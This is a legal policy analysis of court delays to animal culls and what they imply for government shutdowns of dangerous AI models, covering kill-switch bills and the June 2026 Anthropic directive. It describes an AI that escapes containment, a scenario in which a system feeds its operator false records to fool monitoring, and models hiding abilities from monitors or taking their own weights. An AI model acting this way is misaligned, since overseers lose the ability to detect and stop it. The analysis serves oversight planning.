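The farm went to court, and on January 31, the day before the deadline, Justice Michael Battista suspended the order. He reasoned that killing the birds before a court could examine the case would cause the farm irreparable harm (CFJC Today, *Judge freezes order to kill B.C. ostrich herd over avian flu*, 2025). Two higher courts later granted three more stays.

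| Period | Days | Why the birds were still alive |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 to February 1 | 32 | The agency had given the farm time to comply |
| February 1 to May 13 | 101 | Stay until the Federal Court ruled |
| May 13 to June 20 | 38 | No stay, but the agency agreed to wait while a judge considered one |
| June 20 to August 21 | 62 | Stay until the Federal Court of Appeal ruled |
| August 21 to September 6 | 16 | No stay; protests and preparations |
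| September 6 to 12 | 6 | Short stay while the same court considered a longer one |
| September 12 to 24 | 12 | No stay; the agency's operation began on September 22 |
| September 24 to November 6 | 43 | Stay by a Supreme Court judge |

Court orders therefore account for 212 of the 310 days between the agency's order and the cull. Up to 38 more days passed because the agency agreed to wait for a ruling, which it would not have done without the lawsuit. The other 60 days were the time before the original deadline and two periods when the agency was legally free to act.

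Protest explains much of the delay in those two periods. The agency had kept its staff away from the farm since February 26 because of protesters and threats. It got a search warrant on September 3 and asked the police to keep the peace while its staff worked, according to the B.C. RCMP's *BC RCMP’s role during the Canadian Food Inspection Agency cull exercise* (2025). The operation started 19 days later.

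A Canadian judge who is asked for a stay considers whether the case raises a serious issue, whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without the stay, and which side would suffer more. The first is usually easy to meet, because the case only has to be neither frivolous nor vexatious. In June, Justice Sylvie Roussel (2025) found that the farm met all three. The law capped compensation at $3,000 a bird, while the farm put the average price at about $7,500, so compensation would not cover the loss. The appeal would also be pointless if the ostriches were already dead. She accepted that delay could increase the danger from the virus, and tried to limit that danger by ordering a fast hearing. The court heard the appeal 25 days later and rejected it unanimously on August 21.

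In September, Justice Gerald Heckman (2025) still accepted that killing the flock would do irreparable harm, but he refused a further stay because the proposed appeal raised no serious issue and the danger to the public outweighed the farm's loss. Wild birds had begun their autumn migration through the farm and could carry the virus away. He also worried that another stay would encourage other poultry farmers to seek their own, which could in practice suspend the whole policy.

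Twelve days later, Justice Michelle O'Bonsawin of the Supreme Court granted the farm a stay anyway, blocking the cull while her court decided whether to hear the case. The stay gave the farm 43 days. Cassels (2025), a law firm, took the order as a sign that courts consider interim relief justified when officials are about to cull animals. The order is weak support for that view because, as Administrative Law Matters' *Staying the Ostrich Cull* points out, O'Bonsawin never considered whether the farm met the test for a stay.

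On November 6 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. Medicine Hat News' *CFIA says cull over, all ostriches shot dead at B.C. farm* (2025) reported that the shooting began at about 6 pm that day. The agency later said that 314 ostriches were killed.

### What the delay in Canada cost

Other poultry farmers suffered the clearest harm. The agency had to keep a disease-control zone around the farm while the outbreak was unresolved, and from April 1 that zone was the last one in British Columbia. Producers could not send poultry from or through the province to countries that required the whole province to be free of the disease. Heckman noted that two of those countries, Mexico and Russia, had bought nearly $35 million of Canadian poultry products in 2024. That figure covers products from all of Canada and leaves out the other countries affected, so it is not an estimate of the loss.

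It is much less clear whether the delay spread the virus. Heckman found it highly likely that the birds' whole range, about 20 acres of pasture, was contaminated. The agency presented evidence that the strain was among the most virulent of its type that Canada's national laboratory had tested in mice. It also linked the strain to poultry outbreaks in Ohio and Indiana and to a farm worker's hospitalization in February 2025. Heckman did not trace those infections to the farm in the ruling, and the worker fell ill too early for most of the delay to have contributed.

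The farm's owners said that no ostrich had died or shown symptoms since January 15 and that their quarantine was working. The agency disputed this and accused them of failing to disinfect vehicles or report deaths and of letting supporters camp on the property. When inspectors saw wild birds flying in and out of the pens in February, the owners told them that contact with wild birds helped the ostriches build resilience. A court that relies on quarantine to make a delay safe is relying on the people who run it, who in this case did not believe in the danger.

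The case cost the Canadian public about $6.8 million, according to Global News' *B.C. ostrich cull cost almost $7 million* (2026). The police accounted for $3.8 million, the agency for $1.6 million and government lawyers for $1.4 million. A cull in February would also have cost money, and the protests probably added more to the police bill than the stays did.

### Shambo

Shambo was a bullock at Skanda Vale, a religious community in Carmarthenshire, Wales, where Hindu worshippers regarded him as sacred. In spring 2007 he tested positive for bovine tuberculosis, a cattle disease that can also infect people. Jane Davidson, the Welsh minister responsible, refused to exempt him from slaughter.

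The temple's trustees argued that Shambo endangered nobody because he lived apart from other animals. On July 16 the High Court quashed the slaughter decision. According to a summary of *Suryananda, Regina (on the Application of) v The Welsh Ministers*, the court held that killing him would grossly interfere with the trustees' religious freedom and that the government had paid too little attention to that freedom.

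The government appealed. The Court of Appeal heard the case that same week and restored the slaughter decision on July 23. According to a report archived by News Sniffer, Lord Justice Pill accepted that the community would see the killing as sacrilege but thought the minister was entitled to eliminate the risk. Jeremy Brown writes in a case note that the judges did not accept isolation as an alternative because, on a question of public health, they preferred the opinion of the Chief Veterinary Officer and other official experts. Officials killed Shambo on July 26.

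The High Court's ruling therefore protected Shambo for a week. By then he had already spent three months alone in a pen while the community and the government argued over his fate (Milmo, 2007, *Shambo the bull wins legal fight for life*). That isolation probably kept the risk from the extra week very low, and nobody seems to have traced an infection to the delay.

### Geronimo

Geronimo, a stud alpaca, arrived in England from New Zealand in August 2017 and then tested positive for bovine tuberculosis twice. His owner, Helen Macdonald, an alpaca breeder and veterinary nurse, argued that both results were false positives. She blamed the injections of tuberculin, a substance used in skin tests for the disease, that Geronimo had received before the blood tests. Irish Legal News' *Geronimo's last stand* reports that nine other alpacas and llamas had tested positive and showed no trace of the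 disease after officials had them killed.

Macdonald began her legal fight in 2018 and lost in the High Court in 2019. The judge, Mr Justice Murray, described the environment secretary as "the expert decision-maker" whom Parliament had trusted to control disease, according to Francis Taylor Building's *High Court Rejects Claim Over Alpaca Bovine Tuberculosis Tests*. Geronimo lived for at least another 16 months before the government had a warrant to seize him, which a district judge signed in May 2021 (Glass and Buckley, 2021).

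An injunction does not seem to explain that gap. Defra (2021), the government department responsible, said that the environment secretary had carefully reviewed the case several times over the years and questioned expert vets about the evidence. Officials were apparently cautious about killing an animal whose owner had won a lot of public sympathy.

Macdonald lost an appeal against the warrant on July 29, 2021. The government could use the warrant for 30 days from August 5, but Farmers Weekly's *Geronimo gets stay of execution after owner wins case review* described the result of an August 17 hearing as a stay of execution. The next day, Mrs Justice Stacey refused an injunction because she saw "no prospect" that Macdonald could reopen the case. A statement from Macdonald's side, posted by Staveley-Brown (2021), said the government could enforce the warrant from 4:30 pm on August 19. Officials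 killed Geronimo 12 days later, on August 31.

| Case | Positive test | Killing | Known time under a court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostriches | December 31, 2024 | November 6, 2025 | 212 days |
| Shambo | Spring 2007 | July 26, 2007 | 7 days |
| Geronimo | 2017 | August 31, 2021 | 2 days at most |

Geronimo's case was the longest of these, at four years, but it was also the one in which court orders caused the least delay. Officials chose to take most of that time, some of it while they waited for a lawsuit to finish, so the case is poor evidence that courts obstruct safety measures. Waiting by choice can also weaken the government's position, because a judge may reasonably ask why officials who have waited a year cannot wait another week for a hearing.

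### Why the animals' keepers gained time

The argument that helped the ostrich farm most was that killing the birds could not be undone. Every judge who ruled on the point agreed that the cull would cause irreparable harm, including Heckman, who refused the stay. Blake (2025), in *The legal inevitability of the ostrich cull*, argues that the farm was bound to lose because Canadian judges do not review the wisdom of government policy. Court orders still kept the birds alive for 212 days. The irreparable harm argument could also help a plaintiff who feared that a developer would delete an AI model's weights.

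Roussel's reasoning about compensation could help a developer even if nobody planned to delete anything. She treated a financial loss as irreparable because the law would not let the farm recover all of it. If the law also limited what a developer could claim after a government-ordered shutdown, the developer could argue that its lost revenue was irreparable too.

The farm could also ask for a stay at each new stage of the case. The judges had a reason to grant one, since an appeal is worth little if the thing in dispute no longer exists. But the same reason applies at every level of court, and a plaintiff who can pay for lawyers can keep using it until the appeals run out.

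The farm expected its legal fees to exceed $500,000, according to the Western Standard. John Catsimatidis, an American billionaire, said that he and a friend had contributed about US$35,000. Global News' *U.S. billionaire is helping fund fight against B.C. ostrich cull* (2025) reported that he also brought the case to the attention of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. Their money covered only a small part of the fees, so the publicity may have helped the farm more. A popular chatbot would have far more potential donors than an ostrich farm, and 10,000 users giving $50 each would raise $500,000.

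The farm continued to litigate after it lost. In October 2026 it sued the agency, the federal government and the police over 1,200 eggs that the agency had seized. *Ostrich farm sues for loss of dietary pill business* (paNOW, 2026) reports the farm's claim that it was about to use the eggs to start a dietary supplement business with projected revenue of $200 million. Although the government had won in court before it killed the birds, it still has to defend how it carried out the cull.

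A stay can also produce new evidence for the plaintiff. By the summer of 2025, the farm could say that its surviving ostriches had been healthy for months. The Federal Court of Appeal refused to consider this because its task was to judge whether the agency had acted reasonably on what it knew at the time. Otherwise, a plaintiff could win a stay on a weak case and then strengthen the case if nothing went wrong during the delay. A developer could similarly argue that its AI model had done nothing alarming since the shutdown order. That would be poor evidence of safety if the danger was a rare failure, or if the model behaved better because it was being closely observed.

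### How an AI shutdown would differ

An animal cannot be switched off and later restarted, so the judges in these cases had to either leave a possibly infectious animal alive or let officials destroy it. O'Bonsawin's order in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* came closest to allowing a shutdown while forbidding deletion. It left the ostriches with the agency, which already held them, and barred the farm from interfering. The farm could therefore continue its case without having control of the birds. A court could similarly leave a model's weights with whoever had ordered the shutdown, or with a neutral custodian, while the developer argued for a restart.

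The people who sued were also in a much stronger legal position than anyone suing on behalf of an AI system would be. The farm owned the ostriches, Macdonald owned Geronimo, and Shambo's keepers relied on their own religious freedom, so none of them had to persuade a judge that the animal was a legal person. Their cases are therefore much more like a developer's challenge to a government order than like Seth Brunell's attempt to protect entities inside ChatGPT.

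Shambo's case suggests a way to protect an AI system without claiming rights for it. If a religious community regarded a model as sacred, its members could argue that a shutdown interfered with their freedom of worship. Shambo's keepers won with that argument in one court but lost on appeal, although the appeal judges accepted that the interference was grave. A community whose sacred model was helping people build weapons would presumably have a weaker case.

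An American judge would probably be less willing to grant a delay than the Canadian judges were. Roussel needed only a case that was not frivolous, while a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in an American federal court generally has to show a likelihood of success. The ostrich case was also unusual within Canada. According to the Supreme Court's list of the issues in the farm's application, emergency cull orders had arisen hundreds of times in the same outbreak. A determined owner was able to delay a cull by 310 days, but officials should probably not expect such a delay normally if most of the other culls went ahead on schedule.

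The most important difference between these cases and an AI shutdown is speed. Keeping Shambo in a pen for another week would have added little risk, and the ostriches' imperfect quarantine lasted for months without a proven disaster. A running AI system might escape containment within hours. If it had a 1 percent chance of escaping each hour, a shutdown delayed by six days, the length of the shortest stay in the ostrich case, would have about a 24 percent chance of working. Even if the hourly risk were only 0.1 percent, a shutdown delayed for as long as the four Canadian stays combined would have less than a 1 percent chance of working.

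## Whether a government can shut a system down first and answer in court later

American officials don't always have to hold a hearing before they act. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city health inspectors told a warehouse company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they considered rotten and planned to destroy. The company refused and argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled it to a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, and they would owe damages unless they convinced a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

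*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) applied similar reasoning to whole businesses. A federal law required inspectors to halt a surface mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The operator could then ask for temporary relief from the Secretary of the Interior, who had five days to answer. The mining companies pointed to halts that officials had later overturned on appeal. The Court thought those reversals showed that the review procedure worked. It also noted that Congress had defined the danger in fairly specific terms.

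In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a case about household goods seized from people behind on their payments, the Supreme Court identified three features shared by earlier cases in which it had allowed seizures before a hearing. The seizure was directly necessary to an important public interest, there was a special need for speed, and a government official had decided that it was justified under a narrowly drawn law. A real AI emergency would easily meet the first two conditions. The third is a problem in the United States because no law there yet defines when an AI model is dangerous enough to stop.

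These cases establish only when the hearing must happen. Officials still need a law that authorizes them to act, and a judge may be able to suspend their order once a lawsuit begins. The mining law let judges temporarily suspend an order only if doing so would not endanger the public. Congress could set the same limit for AI shutdown orders.

A government should find it easier to defend shutting down an AI model before a court hearing than seizing poultry before one. The Chicago inspectors meant to destroy the food, so the owner could never get it back, whereas a developer that wins its case can restart its model if someone has kept the weights.

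### Emergency powers that already exist

Several federal laws give the president or a department emergency powers over industry, trade, communications or electricity, but Congress wrote none of them with a running AI model in mind.

| Law | What the government can do | Difficulty in using it against an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Its main purpose is to get things made |
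| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings that involve foreign interests during a declared emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Close radio stations in a declared emergency, and wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war | The model could keep running inside a disconnected building |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Order temporary connections between power facilities | It is a power to connect, not to cut off |
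| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Order measures to protect the electricity grid from an attack | The measures must protect the grid itself |

The Defense Production Act is probably the most flexible of these. A president could try to use the Act's allocation power to assign a data centre's processors to other work, which would stop the dangerous model from running on them. A judge might reject this creative reading of the law. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth considered compelling the company under the Act to supply Claude, a use much closer to what Congress intended.

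The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be useful mainly if a foreign government or company were involved. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the act also forbids controls on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes an AI model's answers.

The government has already stretched its electricity powers, but to keep a plant connected to the grid. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes how the Energy Department used section 202(c) for the Campbell power plant, which state and federal regulators had decided customers did not need. That was at least a use of a power to connect, whereas cutting off a data centre would be the opposite.

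If no law authorizes a shutdown, the president cannot rely on the emergency alone. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that he had no power to do this, because neither a law nor the Constitution authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. Congress has not rejected a power to shut down AI systems, but a developer's lawyers would certainly point out that it has passed none of the several bills before it.

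Truman lost, but he kept the mills for 55 days. A trial judge blocked the takeover on April 30, and an appeals court suspended the judge's order the same day. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions under a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest control. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, almost a year after it began. A government that shut down an AI system on doubtful legal grounds might therefore keep it off for weeks or months. That could be long enough to deal with the danger, but a government could also abuse the same delay.

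### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic is the best example so far of a government stopping an AI model before any court was involved. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off for all users by midnight.

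Less than seven hours passed between the order and the shutdown. If a system had a 1 percent chance of escaping each hour, a shutdown that fast would have about a 93 percent chance of happening before the system escaped. But the dispute had begun earlier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, though it later obeyed the order.

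Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In the demonstration it had seen, the technique uncovered a few simple, known software flaws that other companies' public models could find without it. Anthropic complied but objected to withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow weakness, saying that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop new releases across the industry.

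The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them. A letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

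The letter's legal basis looks weak. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and the Harvard Law Review essay examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users connected with certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. The other lets agencies put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

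The essay's main objection is that using a model may not count as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if it "releases" the technology. A person who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or the code, and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The government could reply that a rival can extract much of what makes Fable valuable by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers. Rozenshtein suggests another defence, that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon may itself be controlled technology. The essay's response is that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

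No judge seems to have settled any of this before the dispute ended. Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion asked the court to restore its access during the case because it feared its business would be destroyed, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that it also wanted the judge to cancel the entire order.

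Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, on June 30. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributes the decision to a review of the security concerns and to Anthropic's work with the government. The lawsuit may have added some pressure, but both sides already had good reasons to settle. Anthropic was losing business, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

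Legion's suit is much closer to a realistic threat than Seth Brunell's. It came from a paying customer with a contract and an ordinary business injury, and its lawyers didn't have to argue that an AI has rights. They still took 11 days to file. By then the models had been off for most of the time the restrictions lasted, so the suit could only have shortened the shutdown, not delayed it.

The government was also fortunate that its target was Anthropic, an American company that ran the models on servers it could control and chose to obey the order before disputing it. The order might have achieved very little against a foreign developer, or against a model whose weights anyone could download.

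### When the companies cannot or will not act

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University asked in October 2026 what the authorities could do if a letter were not enough. They rank the possible responses, starting with the most precise and least costly.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | The developer or the business using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
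| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or a cloud provider | The system holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has been hacked |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the data centre | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
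| 6 | Cut off the electricity | A utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

To show how the first rungs might fail, they describe a mid-sized firm that licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space. The licence gives the original developer no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

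This scenario is deliberately moderate. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a system that is dangerous enough to stop, but not so dangerous that everyone would agree to break the law, than with a threat to civilization, where officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Their finding that officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly matters most in the moderate case.

Even a lawful order to cut the power might not stop the system. Data centres have backup power, which kept some of them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Officials would also have to find the right building, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A model could therefore run in more places than it could be trained, including smaller sites that are easier to overlook.

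Going through the courts is more realistic, since a judge could order a reluctant data centre operator to switch off its machines. But disconnecting a data centre this way might take so long that the system could copy itself elsewhere first, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reported.

In this scenario, the delay comes from the government needing a judge's approval before it can act, rather than from a lawsuit to save the AI, which is the delay people usually fear. Every hour spent preparing papers and waiting for a hearing gives the system more time. A law that let officials order a shutdown immediately would remove that wait, but it would help only if they could also carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

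### New shutdown powers

The main American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Its British counterpart, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let the government create what it calls last-resort powers over data centres. A November 2026 California report also made a recommendation on emergency orders. The European Union already has relevant powers under its AI Act.

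| Measure | What officials could do | What happens during a challenge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident | A petition to the Secretary of Homeland Security does not suspend the order | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| California report | Issue emergency orders | Orders would stay in force during court review | A recommendation, not a law |
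| Amendment NC12 | Shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it | The High Court could change or cancel enforcement action afterwards | The House of Commons had not considered it by June 3, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | Going to court does not itself suspend the measure | In force; the power applies from August 2, 2026 |

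All of these would let officials act before a court has reviewed the decision. They differ mainly in what a judge could do next.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to reply, the same period the Court accepted in the mining case, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

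The bill doesn't specify whether that court could suspend the order in the meantime. American appeals courts can ordinarily suspend a federal agency's order while they review it. A developer would probably ask for a suspension, and might not have to wait for the Secretary's reply. The rule that a petition does not suspend the order would then give only limited protection against delay. If the bill's sponsors want judges to keep a dangerous model shut down, they should add a clause like the one in the mining law.

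Customers would probably have a harder time in court than the developer. The bill names only the company that received the order as able to seek review, though it does not expressly bar others from suing elsewhere. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by consumers to federal milk-price rules because Congress had given milk dealers a way to challenge the rules without mentioning consumers. A court could reject a suit by a customer like Legion for the same reason. Someone who sued in the name of the AI system would presumably do even worse.

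The bill covers much less than its name suggests. It applies only to a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary must also decide that an incident has already happened. The incident need not have hurt anyone, because the bill's list of incidents includes a model hiding its abilities from a monitor or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. But a newly discovered weakness that nobody has exploited does not seem to count. The Secretary probably could not have used this law to issue the June directive.

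The bill would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, while OpenAI's agents were taking a test and ran mostly on an unreleased model. Congress could fix this by covering any system that affects computers outside the test, whatever its developer intended.

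If a company defied an order, the Secretary could fine it after notice and a hearing, or ask the Attorney General to sue. The bill gives officials no power to enter a data centre and switch off the machines. Enforcing an order that legally takes effect immediately could therefore still require a judge, the difficulty Colgan and colleagues identified.

NC12 is stronger in this respect. If officials reasonably believed that someone was breaking the rules for data centres, the regulations could let them close the building or turn off its systems themselves. They would have to explain their action to the operator in writing as soon as reasonably practicable, and tell it about its right to apply to the High Court. The court could then confirm, change or cancel what the officials had required, or order compensation.

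The amendment expressly links that notice, and the right to apply to the High Court, only to the enforcement action, not to the original direction to shut down. An operator that obeyed immediately would therefore have to use the ordinary procedure for challenging a minister's decision in court. This looks like a drafting mistake, because an operator that disobeys gets a clearer remedy than one that cooperates.

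The British threshold is also high. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The Secretary of State would also have to report to Parliament within seven days. Members of several parties signed the amendment. Even if Parliament passed it, ministers would have to write detailed regulations before anyone could use the power.

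After a shutdown, the American bill would require the company to keep the weights and the records of what the system did, so a court could still order a restart. The British amendment would require an investigation and measures to prevent a recurrence before the data centre could restart, but it doesn't mention weights, so a frightened operator could delete the model in the meantime.

European law is clearer about the effect of a lawsuit. A company can challenge a European Commission decision in the EU's courts, but under the EU treaties the challenge does not suspend the decision unless the judges order it. But the AI Act is better suited to a slow problem than to an emergency. Before requesting a withdrawal, the Commission may open a dialogue with the company about what it could do instead. If the company then refused to cooperate, the Commission would have to hear its side before fining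 it.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two other American bills that would try to stop a dangerous model before its release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and neither proposal had become law by December 4, 2026.

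Requiring government approval before release would change whom legal delay helps. If the government refused to approve a model and the developer sued, the model would normally stay unreleased until the judge decided. The developer would have to persuade the judge to change the status quo, whereas a developer fighting a shutdown can ask the judge to preserve it. But the requirement would not address a danger that appears months after release, and it would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face, which was never released.

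The prospects for all these bills are uncertain. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague on July 23, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, which should help him if the bill has to wait. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy was reported to be preparing a separate bill, and no vote was scheduled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A draft Senate bill would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed a similar law, California might be unable to act on its own report.

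Most of these proposals depend on officials using the new powers honestly, and critics such as Frazier doubt that the limits on those powers are clear enough. A judge who shared those doubts might be more willing to suspend a shutdown order.

### What sovereign immunity blocks

Sovereign immunity is the rule that people can sue a government only where it has consented or an exception applies. In practice, it mostly prevents people from recovering money, so a government probably could not rely on it to stop a developer from seeking an injunction to delay a shutdown.

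Congress has consented to most of the suits that could delay a federal shutdown order. Since 1976, the Administrative Procedure Act has let people harmed by a federal agency's decision sue for anything except money. The act also allows a court to put the agency's decision on hold while it reviews the case.

A similar exception applies to states. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), railway shareholders sued to stop Minnesota's attorney general from enforcing a law limiting railway rates. The Supreme Court held that a federal judge can forbid a state official to violate the Constitution, reasoning that an official who violates it is no longer acting for the state. A later decision barred federal judges from using this exception to make state officials obey state law. A developer challenging a California shutdown order in federal court would therefore need a federal argument, such as the lack of a fair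 hearing.

Export controls are harder to challenge. The statute behind the June directive exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a plaintiff has to argue that the department clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington applied that demanding standard to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, and left it on an export blacklist while its case for removal continued. Legion would have faced the same difficulty. This may give officials one reason to keep using export controls against AI models even when the controls are a poor fit.

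Immunity matters much more once the model is off and the developer wants compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs by its employees, but its discretionary function exception excludes claims over decisions that involve judgment about public policy. A decision that an AI model is too dangerous to run would almost certainly fall within that exception, even if the decision was careless. The act also excludes claims for interference with a contract, which many customers would want to bring.

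The exception does not protect an official who ignores a specific duty. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine claimed that federal regulators had licensed the vaccine without test results that the law required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because regulators have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The exception would not protect a Secretary's failure to consult them, but the developer would still have to show that this failure caused its loss and that the claim met the tort law's other requirements.

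The developer could not usually sue the official personally either. Under a 1988 federal law, the government replaces its employees as the defendant in most claims over what they did at work. In 1908, the Court let the Chicago inspectors act without a hearing partly because they might have to pay if they were wrong. A federal official who wrongly shut down an AI model would probably pay nothing, and the government might pay nothing too, so that reason for letting officials act first is much weaker today.

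Delay can be more likely when the law will not let the plaintiff recover a financial loss, because a judge may treat that loss as irreparable. A judge did so for the ostrich farm. When the Supreme Court ended the ban on evictions, it likewise noted that landlords had no guarantee of recovering their lost rent.

Governments that want courts to suspend fewer shutdowns should consider compensating companies for shutdowns that turn out to be mistakes. NC12 would let the High Court order compensation, which would make it harder for a British data centre's operator to claim that its losses were irreparable. A similar clause in the AI Kill Switch Act might do more to keep an order in force than a rule about petitions. Compensation could be expensive, since a leading model may earn billions of dollars a year, and officials might hesitate to order a shutdown for fear of the cost. A cap would reduce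 that fear, but it would let a developer argue that its losses above the cap were irreparable.

The Fifth Amendment may already require compensation in some cases. It forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the owner can sue for the money in a special federal court. Owners often lose these cases when the government acted to prevent harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars because they carried a disease that was damaging nearby apple trees. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the value of the cedars.

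But an emergency is not always a complete defence. In 2013 a federal appeals court let a timber company called TrinCo pursue a claim over trees that the Forest Service had burned to control a wildfire. The court held that the government could rely on necessity only if it proved an actual emergency and an imminent danger. A developer could use that case to demand evidence about the danger its model posed. Its claim would be weaker than TrinCo's in one respect, because it would still have the model's weights after a shutdown, whereas TrinCo lost its trees.

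Developers also need protection from lawsuits by their customers. A hospital that lost access to a model might sue the developer for breach of contract, even though the government had ordered the shutdown. Under the Defense Production Act, a company that complies with an order is not liable for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later rules the order invalid. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act similarly protects people who comply with its orders in good faith.

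The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such protection. A developer could still argue that a government order made it impossible to keep its promise, a defence that contract law generally recognizes. That defence would be less certain if the order required only "proportionate" action and the developer chose to shut the model down completely. It would not help a developer that noticed the danger and acted before the government told it to.

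## Whether bonds, fast appeals and contempt rules limit delay

A developer under an order to keep a dangerous model running would want the order lifted within hours. It could go back to the judge who issued it or try a higher court. If neither answered in time, it could switch the model off anyway and risk punishment for contempt. The court may also have required the plaintiff to post an injunction bond, which is money pledged to cover the developer's losses if the order proves wrongful. The bond would probably help least, because it protects the developer rather than the public.

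### What an injunction bond covers

Under Rule 65(c) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff gives security in an amount the judge considers proper. If the court later finds that it wrongfully restrained a party, the security covers that party's costs and damages. The federal government is exempt, so it could sue to shut down a model without giving security.

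A court has wrongfully restrained a defendant if the defendant had a right all along to do what the order prohibited. In 1990, Nintendo obtained an injunction against Galoob, a toy company that wanted to sell a device for cheating at Nintendo's video games. Galoob won the case a year later, and the judge awarded it all of Nintendo's $15 million bond. An appeals court upheld the award in 1994.

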